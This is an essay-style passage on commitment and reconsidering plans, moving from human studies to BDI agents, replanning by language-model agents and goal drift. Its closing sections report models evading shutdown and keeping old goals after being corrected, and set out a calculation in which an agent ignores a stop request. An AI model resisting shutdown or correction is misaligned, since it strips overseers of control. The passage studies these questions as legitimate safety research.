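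Most people therefore seem to fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. This complicates the advice to predict their later choices and bind themselves accordingly, because a person who sees only part of her problem may choose too weak a commitment and lose her deposit. Practice may help. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in which the workers who showed signs of inconsistency were more likely to choose commitment, but only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly.

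### Plans without penalties

McClennen and Bratman are interested in people who keep to a plan with no deposit at stake. Psychologists have studied this by comparing what people intend with what they later do. Prestwich (2015) cites a review of 422 studies and 82,107 participants in which intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That is a strong relationship by the standards of the field, but it may partly reflect habit, since someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and do it.

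Experiments that change people's intentions can test whether intentions affect behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which one randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So strengthening people's intentions does change what they do, but the change in behaviour is smaller than the change in intentions.

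People can narrow the gap by deciding in advance exactly when to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called such decisions implementation intentions. They have the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X", so the viewer might tell herself, "When the credits start, I'll close the laptop." Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that forming these plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one.

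The evidence on these plans now covers 642 tests, with average effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome. Not all of the tests are about persistence, since some concern thoughts and feelings. The plans worked better when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and cared a lot about the goal. Research up to 2025 on children, with nearly 13,000 participants, also shows a small to medium benefit. Individual experiments sometimes find no effect.

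If-then plans help answer Bermúdez's complaint that theorists of resolute choice hardly discuss how anyone manages it. They also suit Holton's view that a tempted person should avoid reopening the question, because the plan already specifies what to do and leaves less to think about. But they can also make people less responsive to the results of their actions. In experiments reported in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, if-then plans helped people learn which responses to make but worsened their performance in a later test, probably because they had learned less about what each response led to. Bratman wanted intentions to be stable but not worshipped, and a plan triggered by cues could make them too rigid.

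### Changed minds and failed execution

To tell whether someone changed her mind or failed to carry out her decision, a researcher needs to know how she ranked the options when she made the plan, how she ranked them when the time came to act, and what she did. Few studies measure all three.

The scheduling experiment comes closest to isolating a change of mind. Before starting any of the day's work, participants assigned themselves less of it, and 90 of the 102 recruits went on to complete the whole experiment, so they revised their plans when choosing, not while working. But the design infers preferences from choices. If a participant set the slider to 24 tasks while still thinking she ought to do 27, she would be weak-willed in the traditional sense, but the data would show a changed preference.

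The gym study measured forecasts and attendance, but nobody asked members at the time whether they would rather go or stay at home. Members may have missed some visits because their preferences changed, and others because they forgot their kit or had a late meeting. They may also have expected to have more free time than they did. In another experiment with real tasks, Gibson and co-authors gave people information about their own past choices. The participants' responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency but were consistent with optimism. An optimist who underestimates how busy she will be can repeatedly abandon her plans without any change in what she wants.

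If-then plans, in which people decide when and where they will act, provide indirect evidence of failed execution. The plans add no reward for acting or penalty for not acting, so they should make little difference if people abandon their goals only because they have come to prefer something else. They do make a difference, so some people probably fail because they miss the moment or never start, as Pollock did with his trip to the grocery store. This evidence isn't conclusive, because making the plan might also change what a person prefers. For someone who has told herself exactly when she will stop, going on may feel more like a defeat.

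A more direct test would offer people, at the critical moment, a free and effortless way to have their original plan carried out. Suppose a button appears at *t2* that will switch off the show for the afternoon. A viewer who now prefers a second episode won't press it. The writer answering emails at half past ten might press a similar button that blocked his inbox. Someone who could resist unaided, but only with effort, would press such a button too, so the experimenter would also have to observe what comparable people do without one.

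### Which self sets the standard

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle the dispute about rationality. If it showed that a viewer preferred to go on at *t2* but stopped anyway, McClennen and a defender of the model could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether she was rational. McClennen would say she was, and the defender would say she was not.

Estimates of harm depend on a similar judgement. Carrera and colleagues calculate that people who took up their contracts to exercise more lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. They use economists' long-run criterion, which leaves out the extra weight people give to the present. This means treating the member's view in advance as correct and her view on the evening itself as distorted. That may be right, but it can't be established from attendance records. Hedden would ask why her view on the evening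 should count for less.

The evidence helps defenders of the rational-choice model in one way. Many people in these studies made a mistake by the model's own standards, because they relied on a forecast of their behaviour that their past behaviour contradicted. A gym member who has come seven times a month all year and signs up to come sixteen times has probably misread her evidence. A defender can criticise her for signing up without saying that she should have gone to the gym on evenings when she preferred not to.

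Trials of if-then plans also give some support to McClennen, whose critics doubted that a free agent could be resolute. The trials show that an earlier decision can change what people do later, even when there is no penalty for abandoning it. But they don't show that people went against the preferences they had when they acted, which is what McClennen's theory was meant to justify.

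## When an artificial agent should reconsider its plan

A programmer can set how often an artificial agent reconsiders its plan and run the agent thousands of times in the same simulated world. Researchers can therefore test the claim in Bratman's planning theory that an agent with limited time and computing power does better overall if it doesn't reopen every decision. Gym attendance records, by contrast, can't show whether a member reopened her decision on a particular evening.

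### Software with intentions

Bratman helped turn the theory into a design in a 1988 paper with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes an agent that commits to the goals it has adopted and screens out new options that conflict with them, unless an option looks important enough at first sight to trigger an override that the designer has defined in advance. A delivery robot on its way to the third floor would ignore a request to fetch the post from the basement but respond to a fire alarm.

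BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents are programs that keep a record of how the world seems to be, a list of results worth bringing about, and a shorter list of results they have committed to. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized the idea in logic in a 1990 article, "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". They define intention in terms of a chosen goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will.

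Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, use a story about a household robot called Bobby to show why commitment is hard to program. Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and drops the cleaning when someone else wants snow cleared from a car. The manufacturer makes Bobby more persistent, but the new version leaves every task until the last moment, is delayed on the way to the shop, and arrives minutes after closing time. A third version starts a three-hour clean at noon and misses the shopping it had scheduled for two o'clock. Van Zee and colleagues conclude that an agent must commit to times as well as goals, and use its existing commitments as assumptions when planning further.

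In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of agent by when they drop an intention.

| Agent | Keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that it has achieved the result |
| Single-minded | It believes that it has achieved the result, or no longer believes the result is possible |
| Open-minded | It believes that it has achieved the result, or no longer has the result as a goal |

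Suppose that Bobby intends to buy beer and learns that every shop has closed for good. A blind Bobby keeps looking, while a single-minded one gives up. An open-minded Bobby also gives up, because Rao and Georgeff's agents only have goals they believe are possible. If the shops are open but Bobby no longer has the goal of supplying beer, only an open-minded Bobby gives up. In the coffee break example, a single-minded viewer would stop after one episode, but an open-minded viewer whose goals had changed by *t2* could go on watching.

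These rules specify the conditions for dropping an intention, but not how often an agent should check whether they are met. Checking takes effort, but an agent that seldom checks may spend a long time pursuing a goal it can no longer achieve.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette 1990) describes a simulation that researchers used to study this trade-off. A simulated robot moves around a grid, filling holes with tiles and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. The grid keeps changing while the robot thinks. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of controlling the robot's reasoning to depend largely on its surroundings.

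In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score by reaching holes that appear and vanish. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. When planning took longer, bold agents did better again.

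Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change, and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world sped up.

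Pollack explains this pattern by the burden of considering new options and the loss from missing good ones, both of which grow as the world changes faster. In a slow world, few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some helps little. In a faster world, the agent has more options to consider and less time, so ignoring those that conflict with its plan helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of the possible tasks, and missing a good one does more harm.

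### Planning by language models

Many current agents run on language models. At each step the model receives a description of the situation and writes its next action, and it may write out a plan first. A common method is to have the model reason afresh before every action. Researchers often measure how much computation an agent uses in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

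Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should make a new plan only when

*V*(new plan) − *V*(old plan) > *C*(tokens) + *C*(delay) + *C*(instability).

*V* is the reward the agent can expect if it follows the plan. On the left, it is averaged over the new plans the agent might come up with. The last cost covers the harm done by frequent changes of course, such as turning back or switching between subgoals. This cost is higher when the agent replans more often and lower when its plans are better.

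They tested different frequencies in Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Some of their agents used a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no extra training. Others used a much smaller model trained first on example games and then by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
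| 70 billion parameters, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every fourth step | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned every fourth step. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and scored hardly better than never planning. The pattern was similar in a second game, where the agent searches a network for a target but can see only nearby points. The agents that planned at every step were the ones that most often went straight back to the point they had just left. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse in this game the more often it planned, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it without a plan.

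The small trained model had the highest score. Paglieri and colleagues found that untrained models couldn't reliably follow an instruction to plan only when necessary, and tended to plan always or never. With reinforcement learning but no example games, the model that chose when to plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 scored by the one that never planned. The small trained model did much better than a trained model that never planned, but the table includes no trained model that planned at fixed intervals. It therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the plans, and the benefit may have come largely from having plans at all.

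*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support to committing to a plan. It studies questions that require looking up data, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. To answer, an agent has to look up Google's figure, find Instagram's parent, look up its figure, and compare the two. One version of each agent chose each lookup after reading the previous result, while the other wrote out the full sequence in advance and revised it only if a lookup failed.

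The two versions were about equally accurate overall, but full plans typically used between a third and half as many tokens. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1 per cent correctly with full plans and 91.2 per cent step by step, but read over four times as much text in the step-by-step version. Accuracy differed more in other cases. Qwen3-235B did 10 percentage points better step by step on questions about Wikipedia articles, and Gemini-3-Flash did 15 points better with full plans on one of the databases.

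Part of Gemini-3-Flash's trouble was that it repeated lookups. It did so in 45.5 per cent of cases when it worked step by step on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 5.9 per cent when it used full plans. A model that can choose again after every step doesn't necessarily reconsider anything. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes the model more likely to change its approach.

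### When replanning helps

Other results favour frequent revision. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to update the rest of its plan after every action and tested it on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions such as picking up an object in a simulated set of rooms. The average success score was 68.2 per cent when the agent updated its plan after every step, 62.6 per cent when it updated every second step, and 53.3 per cent when it updated every fifth step. The agent also needed 24.5 steps on average when it updated every fifth step, compared with 15.8 when it updated after every step.

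This result comes from one small model on one set of tasks, and the model had been trained for updates at every step. Lu and colleagues' main scores, which were generated by another language model, reflect how directly the agent completed the task as well as whether it did, so the longer routes may account for part of the drop. But an average task took only about 16 steps, so a plan that was five steps old didn't take into account what had happened during nearly a third of the task.

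Replanning has had mixed results for agents that use websites. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let agents replan once after failing to complete part of a task. This substantially raised GPT-5-nano's success rate, although the new plans resembled human plans less than the original ones had. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. Planning wasn't the main obstacle, because GPT-5-nano succeeded in only 36.4 per cent of tasks even with a plan based on experts' annotations. It often clicked on things that had no effect or tried to open pages that didn't exist, mistakes that a better plan doesn't prevent. The study didn't compare different frequencies of replanning, so its results show only that replanning after a failure can be worthwhile.

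### How long to leave a plan alone

A simple calculation shows how much the best interval can vary. Suppose that reviewing a plan costs as much as *c* steps of work. At each step there is a small probability *p* that something makes the plan useless, and the agent then wastes its effort until the next review. If it reviews the plan every *k* steps, its average loss per step is about

*c*/*k* + *pk*/2.

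The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the effort wasted on useless plans. The total is smallest when *k* = √(2*c*/*p*), which gives these intervals:

| Cost of a review | Plan fails once in 10,000 steps | Plan fails once in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half a step's work | Every 100 steps | Every 10 steps |
| One two-hundredth of a step's work | Every 10 steps | Every step |

So boldness can be right in one environment and caution in another. This explains much of what Kinny and Georgeff found, but the tests on language models also differ in ways the formula leaves out.

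An agent needs scheduled reviews if it can discover a failure only by reviewing its plan. In the data tasks, a lookup that found nothing valid counted as a failure and prompted a revision, so the agents didn't need scheduled reviews. The slower agents in *PilotRL* had to wait for the next scheduled update even if something had gone wrong in the meantime. The two results don't conflict, because Otani and colleagues tested revision on demand and Lu and colleagues tested delayed revision. Revision on demand can still miss errors, because a lookup that returns a plausible but wrong answer doesn't prompt a revision.

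The formula also assumes that a review never does harm. Suppose an agent can reach its target by going left or right, ten steps either way, and it takes one step left. The target is now nine steps away going left and eleven going right, so an agent that measures distances correctly will keep going left however often it checks. If its estimates are often wrong by three or four steps, it will sometimes turn back, and every extra check gives it another chance to do so. This could explain why planning at every step lowered the score in Crafter, even though the game pauses while the model plans, so planning uses no game time. Training can reduce the problem by improving the plans and the agent's ability to follow them, which may be why Lu and colleagues' agent benefited from constant updates.

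In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also conclude that how far an agent should commit to a plan depends on how uncertain its environment is. But they say that language models still lack a clean test of this. Such a test would vary the uncertainty while keeping the model, its training and the resources used for planning fixed, much as the Tileworld experiments did. Without one, we can infer little about other models from figures such as "every fourth step", and several of the models in these studies were already small or dated when the studies appeared.

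### Whether a maximiser can count the cost of thinking

A defender of the rational-choice model can accept all these findings, since deliberating is an act with its own drawbacks, including the risk of a worse plan. An agent that weighs these drawbacks against the likely benefit will often leave its plan alone. Paglieri and colleagues' rule is also a maximiser's rule, since an agent following it replans exactly when the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks.

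A critic can reply that no agent could apply this rule at every step. To find out how much better a new plan would be, the agent would have to produce one, and by then it would have done most of the work of replanning. It could estimate the benefit first, but estimating also takes effort, and the agent would have to decide whether that effort was worthwhile. At some point it has to rely on a habit or a fixed trigger. The trained model in Crafter relies on a tendency, acquired in training, to replan in some situations and not in others, rather than calculating the two sides of the inequality. This tendency is much like the habits of reconsideration that Bratman describes in people.

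The critic is right that an agent that tries to work out the best act at every step can deliberate more and get worse results than one that usually carries on with its plan. But the rational-choice model, taken as a standard for judging acts, doesn't require agents to deliberate this way. It only rules out acting against their preferences. When a committed Tileworld robot passes a valuable hole that its filter has screened out, it hasn't compared the hole with its current target, so it isn't acting against a preference for the hole.

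These experiments therefore don't test the most serious part of the objection to the model, because none of them isolates an agent that reconsiders, ranks another act higher, and then follows its plan anyway. A programmer could build a resolute agent of McClennen's kind that did this at every step. In Tileworld, it would spend time deliberating at each step and then do what a bold agent does without deliberating, so it would score worse. Its resoluteness would be useful in other problems, such as the sale of the painting, where the seller must be able to rely on the buyer to pay.

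The agents in these tests also had the same overall task throughout and reconsidered only how to carry it out. The time and effort that reconsidering takes can justify leaving a plan alone while its purpose stays the same, but they help little when the purpose changes, as it did for the viewer at *t2* and as it does for an artificial agent that drifts from its assigned goal.

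## Keeping an artificial agent to its goal

The viewer in the coffee break can't ensure that their ranking stays the same from *t1* to *t2*, but a programmer who writes an agent's objective can give it one ranking for as long as it runs. Such an agent would never face a temptation case. It might still abandon good plans for other reasons, and many current agents have no objective written as a formula.

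### Objectives that stay consistent

To rule out the changes of plan that discounting causes, the designer has to meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition that the agent's later weights are its original ones multiplied by a common factor. The condition is sufficient because the value of every plan is then multiplied by the same factor, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged. It is also necessary because, if the relative weight of two steps changes between step 1 and step *k*, someone can offer the agent a choice of rewards at those two steps, sized so that it prefers one at step 1 and the other at step *k*.

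In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the growing reward is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) if the agent collects it at step *n*, so it is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third.

| What the agent cares about | Plan at step 1 | Plan at step 2 | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| This step and the next | Collect at step 2 | Collect at step 3 | Nothing |
| Steps 1 to 10, equally | Collect at step 10 | Collect at step 10 | 10/11 |
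| All steps, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay | Collect at step 3 | Collect at step 3 | 3/4 |

The first agent's horizon moves forward with each step, while the second has a fixed lifetime and by step 10 can gain nothing more by waiting. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) use a fixed lifetime for this reason. They call inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning" because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

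Correctly predicting its own later choices would help the first agent, but it wouldn't determine what the agent should do. If the agent expects to collect at the next step, it should wait, and if it expects to wait, it should collect now. Two policies are therefore stable, collecting at any odd step and collecting at any even step, which yield 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. Lattimore and Hutter consider this lack of a unique answer another reason to choose consistent weights.

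A fixed lifetime requires the designer to know in advance how long the agent will run. Small departures from consistency do little harm, however. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged from the first step, can't exceed roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is ignoring everything beyond a distant enough horizon. Many game-playing programs look only a fixed number of moves ahead, and this seldom hurts their play because few games keep offering a better reward for waiting.

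Consistent weights prevent only the changes of plan that discounting causes. They would not have helped the government in the flood plain example, and an artificial buyer with consistent preferences would still have no reason to pay for the painting after taking it home.

### Programming a resolute agent

An agent can also change its plans because of its attitude to uncertainty. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black and the second suggests the opposite, so they seem to dislike bets whose chances they don't know.

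In this version of Jaffray's example, an agent with this attitude treats a bet on black, or on yellow, as if it had only a one-in-four chance of winning. Someone will toss a coin and then draw a ball. The agent can take a bet before the toss or wait until after it.

```
start --- bet now ----------- $1, plus $100 if heads and black, or tails and yellow
      \-- wait --- heads ---- bet on red:    $100 if red
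               |          \-- bet on black:  $2, plus $100 if black
               \-- tails ---- bet on red:    $100 if red
                          \-- bet on yellow: $2, plus $100 if yellow
```

The early bet wins with a probability of exactly one third, however many of the 60 balls are black, because the coin makes black and yellow equally likely to be the winning colour. The agent therefore values it at $34.30. Waiting, and then betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails, wins in the same cases and pays a dollar more, so at the start the agent values that plan at $35.30. But after heads it would value the bet on black at only $27 and would prefer a bet on red, which it values at $33.30. An agent that reasons backwards foresees this switch, so it values waiting at $33.30 and takes the early bet. It ends up a dollar worse off, whatever happens, than if it had waited and followed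 the plan.

Programmers usually find the best plan by dynamic programming, a form of backward induction that relies on Bellman's principle that the best plan overall consists of the best plans from each later point onwards. Agents that maximise expected utility satisfy this principle, but this one doesn't, because its best plan includes a bet that won't look best when the time comes. The programmer could compare whole plans instead, but there are usually far too many. With five rounds, each a choice between two acts followed by a coin toss, backward induction requires settling 341 choices, while there are more than two billion whole plans.

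Jaffray's method still uses dynamic programming, but only as a tool for drawing up a shortlist.

1. Choose several sets of probabilities for the uncertain events, and find the plan with the highest average gain under each. Dynamic programming works here because averages obey Bellman's principle. None of these plans can be dominated, meaning that no other plan pays at least as much in every case and more in some, since such a plan would have a higher average.
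2. Work backwards through the tree. At each choice point, use the agent's real preferences, but compare only continuations that complete a plan on the shortlist.
3. At the start, adopt the best plan that remains and follow it.

If black, yellow and red each have a probability of one third, the plan to wait and bet on black or yellow has the highest average, so it goes on the shortlist. The agent adopts this plan and, after heads, bets on black even though it would then prefer to bet on red.

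Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect a later self to accept a sacrifice of any size for the plan, and so offers a version that limits the sacrifice. After heads, the agent gives up $6.30 by its valuation at the time, so a $5 limit would exclude this plan. A less demanding scheme allows any act that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This blocks money pumps, but the agent may still combine parts of different undominated plans into a dominated one.

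McClennen struggled to explain what would move a resolute person to comply with her plan. A programmer can build compliance into an artificial agent and set how much the agent will sacrifice, but this doesn't show that compliance is rational. Someone who accepts Hammond's argument for expected utility will say that the designer should have given the agent different preferences, so that it needed no special algorithm. Jaffray replies that people who want help with their decisions may stand by preferences that violate expected utility.

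### Goals given in words

Both remedies require the designer to write down what the agent maximises. Developers usually give a language model its goal in a system prompt, which the model reads before anything else. Training makes models likely to follow this prompt, but doesn't guarantee that they will still follow it thousands of words later. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal.

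Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model, in its system prompt, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and no stock served both goals. The models then received stakeholder emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but did not instruct them to change. The drift score is the share of the budget invested in line with the goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. If the share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

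When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to reduce emissions. A more emphatic prompt, with an instruction to ignore the competing goal completely, greatly reduced drift.

Emphasizing the goal was not enough in another test, where the models had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest runs it kept a few that it should have sold. The models were generally worse at selling old holdings than at making new purchases.

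Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the text given to the models. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless text of the same length produced little drift in most cases, so distance from the prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the model's own past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the length of the nonsense. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern the preceding text contains, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

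A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 steps under pressure. But several did when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal, but had difficulty getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, with a longer inherited record that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

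Most of the models recovered from an inherited record much more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first, than when managing a portfolio. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion. Their results therefore give no general rate of drift, and developers have since released stronger models than any in the study.

### Knowing and doing

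An agent can also keep its goal, work out what the goal requires, and still do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. A standard rule, UCB, scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for having been pressed rarely, and picks the button with the highest score. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 problems of 50 steps each.

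The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. In those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Further training with rewards narrowed the gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with two smaller models and three buttons. When Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct calculated correctly, it chose correctly 41.6 per cent of the time, and a version trained to read research papers did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Random choice would be right 33 per cent of the time. But these models calculated correctly in fewer than one step in six, so wrong calculations were a larger problem than failure to act on correct ones.

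Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred the value *g* it placed on each state from its choices over 3,194 decisions. The belief-action gap is the value it gives up by its own estimated lights:

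gap = highest expected *g* of any available act − expected *g* of the act it chose.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's estimated beliefs about its position became less precise after reasoning, so better information about its position doesn't explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and still walked into it.

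The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with its reports about its surroundings going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Like Altner's Paula, who kept switching between joining the Free French and staying with her mother, the model usually reconsidered without having learned anything new. It was also easy to sway. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, it always switched if it had given the eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even at 0.95 or more.

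### Changed preferences or failed execution

Some of the drift looks like a change of preference. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the models what goal they were pursuing. In the hardest setting, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that differed from its assigned one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers match how the two models had invested. When GPT-4o mini stated a different goal, it resembled the viewer who says at *t2* that she would rather go on. But it could see the record of its trades when it answered, so it may have inferred its goal from what it had done.

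Other cases look more like failed execution. Several of the models that inherited a drifting portfolio named the right goal and spent new money correctly, but didn't sell the old stocks. They resemble the writer who answers emails all morning without giving up his paper. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this kind of failure by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed when simple tasks became long. Even an agent that performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues also found that models made more mistakes when the record contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before acting reduced it.

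The knowing-doing gap is harder to classify. A model that calculates the UCB scores and then presses a familiar button may be failing to follow the rule, or it may prefer a safe payoff to following the rule. Inferring its preferences from its choices doesn't settle which, because the same method would imply that a model that always walked into walls liked walls. Okcu and colleagues' gap is also a rough measure, because their value estimates predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess among four moves.

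An agent may also depart from a plan because it no longer has the plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose plan is stored outside the language model. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had this store, but did so at almost every step without it. The evidence is weak because it comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the agent never completed a level. In the runs without the store, Arjmandi also scored the agent against a plan it never saw. Keeping the plan where the agent will read it again is still an easy precaution against forgetting, though it would not help an agent that reads its plan and acts otherwise.

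If models tend to continue the pattern in their record, much of this drift is persistence in the wrong behavior. A model that has acted correctly for 20 steps resists pressure partly by repeating what it has already done, and the same habit makes it slow to change when its goal requires it to. Holton's resolute runner refuses to reopen a decision he made for good reasons, whereas a model that takes over a drifting portfolio continues with decisions that it never made and that conflict with its instructions.

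### When an agent should stop

Greater persistence isn't always desirable. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct them or shut them down. An agent with a harmful or deceptive aim would also be more dangerous if it could pursue that aim steadily. In one test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits.

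Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent chooses by backward induction and that it cares about tampering with the switch only for its consequences. Given these and four other conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down. Since most goals are easier for an agent to achieve while it is running, a consistent and competent agent seems likely to resist shutdown.

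Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it if his owner tells him to. For an artificial agent, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer to stop when asked.

The first way depends on how far the agent trusts the person who asks. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent, stopping is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance that carrying on will end in catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, it should carry on. If it also thinks people are 50 times as likely to ask it to stop when a catastrophe is coming, a request raises the chance to nearly 5 per cent, and it should stop. But if it thinks they are only five times as likely to ask, the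 chance rises to about 0.5 per cent, and it should ignore the request. An agent that is confident in its own judgement could therefore resist just when its judgement is wrong. The second way doesn't have this weakness, but it requires the designer to have given the agent the right concern for people's wishes.

Experiments suggest that the wording of a request affects whether a model allows itself to be shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solving mathematics problems learned that their next step would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable of the 13 models evaded it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never evaded it and o3 did so in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still did in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply,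 and also by giving a reason for the shutdown. None of the tasks could cause serious harm, and Thorstad thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that agents would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

Another approach is to remove the agent's interest in running longer. Thornley and his co-authors train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they choose at random between a short run and a long one. Such an agent can't be indifferent between all runs of different lengths. If it were indifferent between a short run with one coin and some long run, and between that long run and a short run with two coins, transitivity would make it indifferent between one coin and two. It must leave runs of different lengths unranked, which violates completeness, one of the model's two basic conditions on rational preference. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent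 less useful. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average instead of 100.

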